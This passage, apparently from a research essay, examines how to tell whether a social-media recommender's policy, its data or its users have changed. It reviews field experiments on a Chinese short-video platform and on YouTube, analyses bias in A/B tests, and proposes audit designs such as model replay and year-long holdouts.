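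A dated record of the company's edits would resolve much of this uncertainty. If it showed that the weights, filters and inputs had stayed the same for six months, an auditor who found the system responding differently to the same history and posts could rule out an edit as the cause. If engineers had changed a weight, the auditor could calculate the effect that change alone should have had. The record would also need to show which test version of the feed each account received, since companies often run several at once. Published code is only a partial record, because X can change its weights without releasing new software. Bier disclosed the boost for friends' posts about a month after it took effect, in reply to a critical study.

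To test whether a policy has come to depend on how users change, someone would have to alter how users respond to recommendations and then retrain the policy. Repeating an audit or keeping a record of edits would not show this dependence. A few hundred test accounts could not provide the test either, because they have no tastes to change and contribute almost nothing to the training data. The table compares what an auditor could establish about each kind of change.

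| Kind of change | One audit | The same audit repeated | Repeated, with a full record of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data through the same policy | Yes, by giving accounts different histories | Yes | Yes |
| New weights on the same inputs | No, it measures only the current response | Can detect a new response, but not whether retraining or an edit caused it | Can often identify the cause, if the posts are comparable |
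| An input starts or stops mattering | No, it shows only whether the input matters now | Can detect the change if the test action still registers, but not its cause | Can often identify the cause |
| The policy comes to depend on how users change | No | No | No, though the record might show that engineers added credit for later clicks |
| Users or creators change | No | Only if the auditor also tracks real users and samples what creators post | The same, but with company edits easier to rule out |

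## A field experiment on whether the recommender or its users had changed

Testing whether users or the recommender have changed permanently requires an experiment on real people, preferably with the platform's own logs. Luo, Yao and Zhang used such logs in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, published in June 2026. They followed 200,000 users of a large Chinese short-video platform for nine weeks, after the platform had briefly changed the ranking for half of them. They conclude that the recommender learned from the change and kept behaving differently after it ended. They could see what the platform served and what people played, but not the model.

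### One boosted video

The platform has more than 400 million daily users. It serves a typical user about 400 videos a day, and the user watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. As on X, the ranking score combines weighted predictions of what the user will do. The predictions use the time of day and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user's tastes, inferred from past engagement.

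In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos for the platform telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a bonus *b* to the scores of these videos for a random 10% of its users:

score = *f*(user, video, context) + *b*

The platform didn't tell the researchers how large *b* was. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and it stopped once a user was shown one.

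Luo and colleagues sampled 100,000 treated users and 100,000 control users, all active on the first day. Reminders reached 18.48% of the treated users and, through the ordinary ranking, 2.26% of the controls.

Users who stayed off the app between 1 and 5 a.m. all week could not get the boost. Among them, treated and control users saw reminders at nearly the same rate (1.87% and 1.78%) and used the app equally. The campaign might have influenced who stayed off the app at night, so the researchers repeated the check with people who hadn't used it at night in the week before the campaign. Total use again didn't differ significantly. Late-night use was slightly lower in the treated group, with borderline significance, so the reminders may have worked as intended on a few people. Live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranking doesn't control, didn't change in the full sample either.

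### Two months of later nights

The campaign backfired for most people. During the campaign week, treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than control users, and 2.18% more time overall. Only about one in six treated users saw a reminder because of the boost. If the whole effect came from those users, their late-night use rose by 93%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are unusually large for a change to at most one of 400 daily recommendations.

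The researchers also estimated the effects week by week, which gives slightly different figures for the campaign week:

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 4 | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| 8 | +3.60% | Not significant |

The late-night effect is statistically significant in every week. The effect on total use is much less certain after the campaign, and in three of the first six weeks it is significant only at the 10% level.

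The mix of videos also changed. Games made up 3.92% of the control group's feed. In the eight weeks after the boost ended, they made up about 4.07% of the treated group's feed, which is 3.89% higher in relative terms. Anime and sports also gained share, while books, cars and farming lost it. Since the boost was no longer active, something else must have kept the feeds different.

### The inaction zone

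Luo and colleagues explain this with a model in which users never change. Let θ be the share of celebrity-related content that would suit a user best, and *m* the system's estimate of it. The system fills a share *m* of the feed with such content. Match quality is 1 − (θ − *m*)², and users watch more when it is higher.

New evidence moves the estimate a fraction ω of the way towards θ, and ω is larger when the evidence is more informative. But changing the policy has a cost *K*, which stands for retraining, engineering work and internal approval. The system therefore keeps its old policy unless the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold, and the range within that threshold is the inaction zone. If viewing equals match quality, the threshold is √*K*.

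Suppose θ is 0.5, the system's estimate is 0.2, and *K* is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.1. The system rarely shows this user celebrity content, so it collects little evidence of whether they like it. With ω at 0.2, a week of routine data moves the estimate by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which is below the threshold, so the policy doesn't change. A boosted video produces more informative data, which raises ω to 0.5. The estimate then moves by 0.15, which is above the threshold, so the system raises the share of celebrity content to 0.35 and keeps it there after the boost ends. Match quality rises from 0.91 to about 0.98.

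The bug that forced the two-item recommender to show the provocative item had a lasting effect because it changed people. Here, the forced showing only reveals what users already liked.

The model allows only one round of evidence before the system decides. If the system kept its evidence, a second and third week of the same routine data would raise ω to 0.33 and then 0.43, and the estimate would cross the threshold in the third week without any campaign. The inaction zone would then delay the update rather than prevent it, unless routine data carried no information or the system discarded them. A delay would fit the results quite well, since the control group would gradually catch up and the effect would fade. The effect would also fade if treated users slowly went back to their old bedtimes.

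It is also unclear whether the platform has such a threshold. One passage of the paper describes the system as learning continuously, and another describes it as updating in batches, though Luo and colleagues say that *K* isn't meant as a literal engineering cost.

### What the system served and what people played

The obvious rival explanation is that the celebrities worked as advertising. Someone who sees a favourite actor at 2 a.m. might be reminded how much they enjoy this sort of entertainment, and watch more of it for weeks. To separate this from learning by the system, the researchers split viewing into two factors:

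videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that are played

They take the first factor to reflect the system and the second, which they call the conversion rate, to reflect the user. Both factors changed, and the table gives the relative changes for five of the 38 categories.

| Category | Share of feed, campaign week | Share of feed, weeks 1–8 | Conversion rate, weeks 1–8 |
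|---|---|---|---|
| Games | +3.85% | +3.89% | +1.35% |
| Anime | +2.19% | +2.45% | +0.94% |
| Celebrity entertainment | +1.46% | +0.58% | +0.84% |
| Cars | −1.47% | −1.79% | +0.33% |
| Books | −2.42% | −2.41% | +0.57% |

They argue that an advertising effect should raise conversion most in categories related to celebrities. They measured relatedness by how often a category appeared before the experiment in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content. Related categories gained much more of the feed than unrelated ones (slope 797, *p* < 0.001). Conversion rose in almost every category, and only slightly more in related ones (slope 153, *p* = 0.23). They conclude that the system had moved the feed towards related categories and also become better at picking videos within each category.

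The slope is not significant, and it is probably not large either. Its *p*-value of 0.23 implies a plausible range of roughly −100 to 400, well below 797. So feed shares and conversion rates seem to follow different patterns.

The weak point is the assumption that a change in what users want would show up in conversion. Suppose the system shows someone 16 game videos a day and they play 4, or 25%. Then an advertisement makes them keener on games, and they play 5 of the 16. The system responds by showing them 20, but the four extra videos are less appealing and they skip them, so they still play 5, which is again 25%. The split now shows a higher share of games and no change in conversion, so Luo and colleagues would attribute the shift to the system, even though the user changed first and the system responded as it always would have. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems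 has limited polarization effects* describes this circularity between tastes and recommendations as a severe problem for research on persuasion.

Conversion doesn't depend only on the user either. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) compares how likely Netflix users are to watch a title recommended to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. In its model, 51.3% of the gap exists because the people who get the recommendation were already more likely to watch. Another 41.9% exists because a recommendation affects those people more than others. Only 6.8% is the effect that recommending the title would have on an average user. If the short-video platform is at all similar, its conversion rates depend heavily on how well it matches videos to people. That supports the researchers' explanation of the broad rise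 in conversion, but it also means that neither factor can be attributed to the recommender alone or to its users alone.

Their other arguments against the advertising explanation are mixed. If the campaign had made people fonder of the platform in general, live-stream viewing should have risen, and it didn't. They also point out that one video in 400 is a much smaller dose than in advertising studies that found lasting effects across categories, but one video is also very little for a recommender to learn from. If the change in games came only from people who saw a reminder because of the boost, games rose by about 24% in their feeds, while celebrity entertainment, the category the campaign promoted, rose by under 4%. It seems odd that a recommender would respond mainly with games if it had just learned that these users liked celebrity videos.

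The researchers also report that the effect on recommended celebrity content was largest among users who had previously been shown a moderate amount of it, as their model predicts. The differences between user groups are not statistically significant, so this result adds little evidence.

### Later hours or a lucky draw

Part of the change in the feed might be explained without learning or advertising. Time of day is an input to the ranking, so people who stay up later see more of whatever the system serves at night. Suppose games fill 3% of someone's daytime feed and 6% of their night feed, and they see 300 videos by day and 100 by night, so that games fill 3.75% of the whole. If they see 115 videos at night instead, the share of games becomes 3.83%, a relative rise of 2.2% under the same policy. But this can't explain much of the rise in the later weeks, when late-night viewing was up by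 only 5%. The same calculation then gives a rise of 0.7%, while the measured rise in games stayed at 3.9%.

The steadiness of the changes for games and books is a little suspicious. They were practically the same in the campaign week as in the two months after it, whereas the late-night effect halved after the campaign. If the system had needed to collect responses before updating, the changes for games and books should have been smaller at first. A chance difference between the groups, with slightly more game fans among the treated users, would have been constant from the start.

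The published balance checks cover demographics and time spent on the app, but not the categories in people's feeds. The category results also count every user-day as a separate observation, with no stated correction for the similarity between one person's days. This can make results look far more certain than they are. The effect on total use in the campaign week is nearly 13 times its standard error in the daily analysis, but under 5 times in the weekly analysis, which has one observation per person.

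With 100,000 people in each group, chance probably doesn't explain the result for games. If the share of games varied between users with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points (an invented figure), a chance gap would rarely exceed 0.05 points, and the measured gap is 0.15. Chance could explain many of the smaller effects, around 1%, and because people who like one kind of entertainment often like others, a group that happened to include more entertainment fans would show increases in several related categories. The paper also compared the first slot in each batch of recommendations on day one with the main results, and found no systematic difference in how many categories had shifted. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that the boost didn't affect the top of the feed, but it could also mean that the groups' feeds already differed before the system had time to learn much. Comparing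 category shares in the week before the campaign would show whether they did, and the researchers had data from that week.

### Where the change was stored

Luo and colleagues' section on spillovers bears more directly on what changed than they seem to intend. The platform trains its model on everyone's data, so what it learned from treated users could have altered the control group's feeds as well. They expect this effect to be small, because only 10% of users were treated and each user's embedding depends mostly on that user's own history. Any spillover would make the two groups more alike, so they call their estimates lower bounds, which is reasonable as a claim about the size of the effect.

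The same model served both groups. If retraining had simply made it favour games, it would have shown more games to everyone, and the groups would not have differed. The gap must have started with a difference in either the users themselves or the system's records of them. Retraining could widen it only by changing how the model responds to those records, for instance if it learned that people who finish a celebrity's reminder tend to like games.

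The "policy update" that the researchers infer could therefore be new data passing through an unchanged policy, like the pottery videos at lunch. The Netflix model of Zielnicki and colleagues works this way, because it uses one shared set of parameters to calculate every user's preferences from their viewing history. In a system that learns a separate list of numbers for each user, adding a film to someone's history would change their list at the next retraining. An engineer might well call that an update to the model, even though the data and the effect on the feed could be the same in both systems.

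On the strict reading, the campaign changed the causal structure, but only for a week. While it ran, a video's score depended on which group the user was in and on whether they had already been served a reminder. Both dependencies disappeared when the bonus ended. The lasting effect is better described as a change in the state of the system, its users or both.

The platform could also keep a copy of the model from before the campaign and run it on the treated and control users' records from after the campaign, with the same pool of videos and the same time of day. If the old model also recommends more games to treated users, the new data are enough to explain the gap, but if only the retrained model does, retraining mattered. To find out whether the records differ because people's tastes had changed, the platform would also have to briefly serve both groups the same selection of videos and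 compare what they play. If treated users played no more of the games than control users did, the system had probably learned about a taste they already had.

### Pushing the record without the person

Some other experiments make a temporary change and keep measuring behaviour after it ends. According to a seminar abstract, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) paid users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, either to switch off personalisation or to stop using the app for four weeks. If habit kept people watching, a month away should have reduced their later use, but the users who stopped went back to using Douyin about as much as the control group. Those who had switched off personalisation used it less afterwards. The system may have become worse at predicting what they liked, but they also came away with a more negative view of Douyin, so the users themselves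 may have changed.

*Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that is much closer to what the sleep-reminder study needs. In it, 2,142 frequent YouTube users were given a browser extension that recorded their recommendations and viewing for a month. After the first week, the extension spent two weeks playing news videos in a hidden tab for some participants. YouTube logged these videos as watched, although the participants never saw them. Other participants got a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group got nothing.

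The hidden videos led YouTube to recommend more news, and people watched more of it. Yu and colleagues describe both increases as sustained, and they tracked participants after the extension had stopped interfering. The banner, which targeted the person rather than the algorithm, had no observable effect.

Advertising can't explain the first step, since nobody saw the videos. Retraining is also unlikely to explain it, because a couple of thousand people can hardly affect a model that serves 1.7 billion visitors a month. So false entries in a viewing history, passed through an effectively unchanged policy, were enough to shift both the feed and what people watched. This makes the same explanation more credible for the Chinese platform, though the YouTube intervention was far larger than one short video.

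It is less clear what kept the news coming after the push ended. The hidden videos presumably stayed in people's histories, alongside news they had since chosen to watch. A repeat of the experiment could separate the two influences by deleting the hidden entries at the end of the second week of playing. This is feasible because the extension used in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of election misinformation on YouTube, deleted the search and watch history it had created partway through the study. If the extra news then disappeared from the feed, the hidden entries had been sustaining it. If it stayed, people's own viewing since the push was probably enough to keep it there.

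## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

In many ordinary A/B tests of recommenders, as in the experiment on the Chinese platform, clicks from both groups go into one pool, which trains the software that serves both groups. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

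### Two versions trained on one pool

Suppose *h* is 0.3 in the two-item recommender, and the company tests two versions of the blind learner, each on half of its users. Version A has shown only the calm item. Version B starts by showing each of its users the provocative item once, which changes 30% of them. Engineers then try the provocative item on a small sample from each group and retrain both versions. The item gets a click rate of 0.40 in group A and 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 in group B.

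If each version trained only on its own group's clicks, A would keep showing the calm item and B would switch to the provocative one. With pooled clicks, both versions learn an average click rate of 0.475 for the provocative item, which is below the calm item's 0.5, so both show everyone the calm item. All users then click half the time, and the test finds no difference between the versions. But if the company launches B to everyone, the provocative item's average will rise to 0.55 and B will switch to it.

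When *h* is 0.5, the pooled average is 0.525, so both versions show the provocative item. Group A's users therefore get an item that A would not have selected from its own data.

Brennan and colleagues found signs of symbiosis bias on a large commercial recommender. The company had randomly assigned whole countries to treatment or control, and the treatment boosted recently published content. Before the test, some control countries had consumed much the same content as the treated countries. During the test, people in those control countries engaged more with the boosted content than people in other control countries did, although their algorithm did not boost it.

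Brennan and colleagues argue that a test should measure the loop between a version and its own users, because that loop will still exist after launch, and suppress only the loop between the two versions. The simplest way is to train each version on its own group's data. A company can also put similar users in the same group, so that people whose data most affect one another's recommendations get the same version, or it can split the items as well as the users. However, splitting the data makes both versions worse because each has less to train on, and if one worsens more than the other, the test has a new bias.

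### Weighting the shared data

Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes keeping the data together and weighting them. Let *p* be the share of users in the treatment group, and let *e*(*x*) be the probability that a recommendation of item *x* in the pooled data came from that group. A separate model estimates *e*(*x*). Each data point then counts

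*e*(*x*) / *p* when training the treatment version

(1 − *e*(*x*)) / (1 − *p*) when training the control version

For example, suppose the groups are equal in size, and long videos make up 60% of recommendations in the treatment group and 40% in the control group, so they make up 50% of the pooled data. A long video in the pooled data has a 0.6 chance of coming from the treatment group, so it gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when the treatment version trains, and a short video gets a weight of 0.8. Long videos then have a weighted share of 60%, as they would if the treatment version had trained only on its own group's data, but it has trained on data from both groups.

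Si tested this on a simulated video platform that ranked 100 candidate videos by a weighted sum of two predictions: whether the user would finish the video and how long they would watch. Si ran 100 tests with slightly different weights for the two groups, each test involving 1.28 million users. In another 100 tests, both groups had the same weights, so any significant difference was a false alarm. A sound method should give a false alarm in about 5% of these tests.

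| How the versions trained | Bias in the effect on viewing time | Spread between repeats | False alarms, viewing time | False alarms, share of short videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On pooled data | −0.059 | 0.009 | 7% | 4% |
| Each on its own group's data | 0.008 | 0.042 | 65% | 94% |
| On weighted data | −0.005 | 0.012 | 9% | 45% |
| Not retrained during the test | −0.047 | 0.008 | 6% | 6% |

Weighting removed most of the bias without the large spread that came from splitting the data. Any experiment that trains models separately risks similar false alarms. Two identical models diverge by chance when they are trained on data from different people, and the usual significance test accounts for chance differences between users but not between models. An experimenter therefore needs to train several copies of each model to measure how much identical ones differ.

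The basic weights also assume that a person's group affects their response only through the item they are shown. This is false if recommendations have changed people. In the test of versions A and B, engineers sampled the provocative item equally often in both groups, so every data point would get a weight of 1 and the average would stay at 0.475.

Si notes that the estimate of which group a data point came from can also use the user's response. With *h* at 0.3, a click on the provocative item has a 0.55/(0.55 + 0.40) = 58% chance of coming from group B. When B trains, that click gets a weight of 1.16, and a showing without a click gets 0.86. B's weighted average is then 0.475 × 1.16 = 0.55, the same as if B had trained alone.

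### When a shared test still picks the better version

A company may not care about the exact size of an effect as long as it launches the better version. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, study when a test with pooled data correctly identifies that version. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks from options whose average payoffs are unknown. It divides its picks between exploring (trying options to learn about their payoffs) and exploiting (choosing the option that has done best so far).

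Suppose users click one item 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. A greedy algorithm shows each item once, then always shows the one with the higher click rate so far. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that the better item gets no click on its only trial while the worse one gets a click. The algorithm then shows the worse item forever, because that item's click rate never falls to zero and the better item's rate stays at zero. So when the algorithm runs alone, its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of users.

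A test with pooled data might compare the greedy algorithm with one that keeps trying both items from time to time. The greedy algorithm then learns from the other's trials without incurring the losses they cause. Li and colleagues prove that its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the test lasts, while the other algorithm's loss keeps growing. The greedy algorithm therefore wins the test, although it would do worse after launch. In general, they find that pooled tests pick the right algorithm when the worse one explores too much, and the wrong one when it explores too little.

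They suggest a warning sign that companies could easily check for. Companies usually give a new version to a small share of users first, then increase that share. If overall results get worse as the apparent winner gets more users, its advantage may have depended on data from the other version.

In these proofs, each item's click rate is fixed regardless of what people have seen before, so the results don't cover users who change. A reliable choice between two versions also wouldn't show why one won. The five experiments below are meant to answer that question.

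### Replaying old histories through archived models

One experiment needs no live users. A company saves its prediction model, weights and filters every month, then runs the same stored user histories and pool of posts through each saved version. It then changes one input at a time, for instance by deleting the likes from every history, and records which posts change rank.

The company can also combine parts from different dates, such as the old prediction model and the new weights. This lets it separate the effect of an engineer's edit from the effect of retraining, which an outside auditor can't do.

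Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, define two measures that suit this experiment. Reachability is how far users can steer their own recommendations. For item *j* and a horizon of *k* steps, it is

max over *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ of P(the system shows the user *j* at step *t* + *k*)

where each *f* is a rule the user could follow for rating whatever the system shows them at one step. A backward-looking version edits the ratings that the user gave over the past *k* steps, retrains the system, and checks what it would recommend now.

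To measure stability, an auditor changes one user's ratings as much as possible and records how much another user's recommendations shift. A smaller shift means greater stability. Reachability mostly concerns a user's own record, whereas stability concerns what the model learns from everyone else, so together they separate two routes by which data reach a feed.

An auditor with full access to the model can calculate which way to change the ratings. An auditor who can only submit queries has to nudge the ratings slightly each way and compare the outputs. Sharma and colleagues tried both methods on about a million film ratings by 6,040 users. The query method found smaller gains in reachability than full access did, so an outsider who reports low reachability may not have found the best ratings.

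In the same study, matrix factorisation, which summarises each user and film as a list of numbers, gave users more reach on average than a recurrent network that processed their histories in order. But it was less stable, so it also gave other users more influence over each person's recommendations.

In the two-item recommender, a drop in reachability can reveal a lost dependency. If the informed learner infers a user's state from their clicks, a user whose feed has turned provocative can get the calm item back by ignoring the provocative one, so the calm item has a reachability of 1. If engineers delete the state and the resulting blind learner shows everyone the provocative item, the calm item's reachability falls to 0, because one person's clicks hardly affect the pooled average.

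If only weights and data have changed, the same inputs should affect the feed in every saved version, though by different amounts. An input that has no effect in January's version but affects the feed in December's would be evidence against that view, at least on the strict reading, which places training outside the system. If the lasting changes are in users and creators, all the versions should produce much the same feed from the same user history and pool of posts, and differences between feeds over time should come from the newer histories and posts. Replay can't test whether the policy depends on how users change, because stored histories don't change in response to a model's recommendations.

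### Old and new models for new and exposed users

To find out how people react, a company has to serve the saved models to live users. It takes people who have just joined and people who have used the platform for a long time, and randomly assigns each person to an old or a new model. On a small share of visits, it shows an item chosen at random instead of the model's pick. The experiment measures what each model picks for each group, and how each group responds to the same item.

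The experiment uses the two-item recommender with *h* at 0.1, with the old model taken from before the bug and the new one from after it. By then, exposed users have seen the provocative item three times.

| | Old model shows | New model shows | Click rate, calm item | Click rate, provocative item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | Calm | Provocative | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Exposed users | Calm | Provocative | 0.5 | 0.536 |

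The item shown depends on the model and not on the user, so the policy has changed. Neither version of the policy uses a person's state. The click rate on the provocative item depends on the user and not on which model serves it, so the users have changed too.

New users make 0.1 fewer clicks per visit with the new model than with the old one. A before-and-after comparison would make it look as if retraining added 0.036 clicks per visit, because it would compare new users using the old model (0.5) with exposed users using the new model (0.536).

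To check whether *h* has changed as well, the company would have to follow new users through three showings of the provocative item. Their click rate would reach 0.536 if *h* is still 0.1, and 0.73 if it has risen to 0.3.

The view that only weights and data change predicts that the models will recommend different items, and that new users who see the same items as the exposed users will end up in the same state. If users have changed and the software hasn't, both models will recommend the same items to the same person, and only the click rates will differ. The new model favours items popular only with exposed users, which fits both the view that the policy depends on how users change and the fixed-graph view. The experiment can't be used to distinguish these two views because *h* is the same in every cell.

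On a real platform, people with years of exposure are those who chose to stay, so they may always have differed from newcomers. They also have longer histories, so a personalised model would rank posts differently for them. The old model may also be bad at ranking posts on subjects that didn't exist when it was trained. Using short histories for everyone and a common pool of older posts would help with the last two problems. Ruling out the first requires randomly assigning people to exposure, which only a long experiment can do.

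There is also an ethical problem, because putting 1,000 newcomers through three showings would permanently change 271 of them. It would be better to study something people can change back, such as which accounts they follow.

### Twin worlds with different users

A company can run the retraining test of Kenton and colleagues in a simulation, since nobody can set *h* for real people. It builds two simulated worlds with identical users, items and immediate click rates. The worlds differ only in how readily a recommendation changes a user. The company then trains a policy in each world with its real training software and compares what the two policies recommend for the same histories.

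Si's false alarms show why one recommender per world isn't enough. With ten in each, the company can check whether policies from different worlds differ more than policies from the same world do.

The informed learner shows new users the calm item both in the world where *h* is 0.1 and in the world where it is 0.3. The blind learner and the planner show them the calm item in the first world and the provocative item in the second. Two further runs with *h* at 0.3 distinguish the blind learner from the planner. One adds the user's state to the data, and the other removes credit for later clicks.

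The company can test the effect of sustained optimisation by running the twins once with a month of logs and again with a year. If the policies differ only with the year of logs, longer training let the dependency take effect without anyone editing the system.

Defenders of the fixed-graph view must expect the twins to agree if they have named this dependency as one that will stay absent. The rival view implies that the twins will differ. The view about users and creators implies nothing about what the policies will do, but under it the simulated people could end up different even where the policies agree.

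The simulation can show that a policy responds to *h* even if it models *h* inaccurately. But it must be realistic to show that the response matters at real-world values of *h*, which no simulation can establish.

A limited version might be possible on a live platform, because companies partly control how exposure changes people. On X, for example, users who got the algorithmic feed followed more of the accounts it showed them. X could remove the follow button from recommended posts for one large group, so that those users had to visit a profile to follow someone. It could then train separate models for that group and a comparison group, and run both models on the same histories. If their outputs differed by more than chance, that would mean the policy depends on how readily users follow the accounts they are shown.

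### Clicks against surveyed value

None of these experiments separates the effect of optimising for engagement from the effect of retraining, because a system that learns from its own output might drift whatever its goal. To separate the two, a company can train two copies of the same model on the same recommendations, one to predict engagement and the other to predict whether users say in a survey that a post was worth their time. It then freezes one version of each copy at launch and retrains another every month on data from its own group of users.

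The frozen versions matter because the goals produce different feeds from the first day, as Milli and colleagues found when they re-ranked people's tweets by stated preference. Suppose that after six months provocative posts fill these shares of the four feeds (the figures are invented):

- Engagement, frozen: 30%
- Engagement, retrained: 42%
- Surveyed value, frozen: 20%
- Surveyed value, retrained: 24%

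Retraining has added 12 points to the engagement feed and 4 to the other, so 8 of the 12 points depend on engagement being the goal. An experimenter who compared only the two retrained feeds would attribute the whole 18-point gap to months of optimisation, although 10 of those points were there without retraining.

The fixed-graph view predicts that both retrained versions will use the same inputs as their frozen counterparts but weight them differently. If engagement makes a policy depend on how users change, the retrained engagement version should move furthest towards items that do well only with people it has already changed. If the lasting effects are in users, the four groups should keep behaving differently after the company gives them all the same feed.

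Few people answer surveys, so the company would have to train the engagement copy on an equally small sample of clicks. Otherwise the two copies would also differ in how much data they were trained on.

The loop can also affect survey answers. Suppose the calm item satisfies 50% of users, and the provocative one satisfies 20% of new users but 90% of those it has changed. The provocative item's average survey score after one showing is 0.2 + 0.7*h*, which exceeds the calm item's 0.5 when *h* is above 0.43. A blind learner trained on surveys would then switch to the provocative item, as one trained on clicks does at a lower *h*.

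### Holdouts that last a year

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a set of proposals from an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms start a new holdout every year and run each one for at least 12 months. Held-out users would keep the design the platform had when their holdout began. The company would compare them with everyone else on retention, survey answers and measures of harm, publish the totals, and let an outside auditor check the work. Meta and Twitter have already published results from multi-year holdouts in which some users got no advertisements or no personalised feed.

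Moehring and colleagues point out that the company must keep retraining the holdout's models, or the held-out users will have an artificially poor experience and the main product will look good by comparison. The choice of training data also matters for a causal test, because if the production group's clicks train the holdout's models, a year of changes in those users will affect the holdout's feed as well.

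A test of structural change needs two held-out groups of users, both on the original design. One group keeps a frozen model, while the other gets a model retrained only on that group's data. The difference between the two groups is the effect of retraining. The retrained group differs from everyone else mainly because of a year of engineers' edits, but also because the production model learns from far more data.

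At the end of the year, the company replays the same histories through all the models, then gives every group the same feed for several weeks. This improves on the comparison between new and exposed users because exposure was assigned at random, not chosen by the users. If the groups still behave differently, the users have changed; otherwise, the differences were in what the system served. Either result is compatible with the fixed-graph view, but under that view replay should reveal no new inputs in the retrained model. If the policy instead depends on how users change, that model should have moved towards items whose clicks come from changed users, which would then have to be confirmed in the twin worlds.

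Training a separate model on the holdout group's data requires many more held-out users. With a far larger comparison group, the company needs roughly 20,000 held-out users for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in the share of users who stay, from about 50%, at the 5% significance level. But 20,000 users probably produce too little data to train a competitive ranking model, so the holdout group would have to be much bigger. The company would also need several such groups to measure how much models differ by chance.

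Even this design misses changes in creators, since all the groups see posts by the same people. The company could assign creators to groups too and show their posts only within the group, which would leave everyone with fewer posts to choose from. Or it could randomise countries that share little content. But few such countries exist, and an election in one of them could swamp the effect of ranking.

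A case at TikTok shows the ethical limits of such experiments. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes a confidential company review reported by Bloomberg. TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users, including a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. WSHU's *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (2026) puts the group at 15 million Americans and says the company wanted to know whether the protection would reduce engagement. The reports don't establish that the missing protection caused the teenager's death, but that uncertainty does little to justify withholding it.

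Moehring and colleagues had already proposed an exception for such cases, under which the holdout may also receive changes designed specifically to prevent direct and immediate harm without increasing engagement or revenue. An experimenter would have to log these changes as edits to both groups. Some of the effect under study might disappear, but that is acceptable. Moehring and colleagues also advise including extra minors in holdouts, because minors may be at greater risk. That advice is harder to reconcile with the TikTok case, in which two US senators have asked the company why its control groups included minors at all.

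### Who could run them

Replay is the obvious first experiment, because it needs little beyond storage and computing and exposes nobody to a worse feed. The main risk is to privacy, since the histories are personal data, but the company can replay them on its own machines or use invented ones. Academics can build twin worlds with open-source recommenders today, although the results would be about those recommenders, not TikTok's. The other three experiments need a platform's cooperation.

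Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request non-public data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. The Act also provides for research on publicly accessible data, a term that had no settled definition when Moehring and colleagues wrote in March 2025. Access to data could let outsiders analyse a holdout that a company had already run. It probably doesn't entitle them to have a model retrained or to decide which users get which feed, so they would still need the company to run new experiments.

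The table shows which kinds of change each experiment could detect if a company cooperated fully.

| Kind of change | Replay | Old and new models | Twin worlds | Clicks against surveyed value | Year-long holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data through the same policy | Yes | Yes, if one model treats the two kinds of user differently | No | Yes, in the frozen versions | Yes, in the frozen group |
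| New weights on the same inputs | Yes | Detects a new policy, but not what changed in it | No | With replay, and shows how much is due to engagement | With replay, and separates retraining from edits |
| An input starts or stops mattering | Yes | Detects a new policy, but not what changed in it | Only with replay | Only with replay | Only with replay |
| The policy comes to depend on how users change | No | No | Yes, for the simulated users | Suggestive at most | Suggestive at most |
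| Users or creators change | No | Users, if the two kinds were alike to begin with | No | Users, once all groups get the same feed | Users, and creators if the company splits them too |
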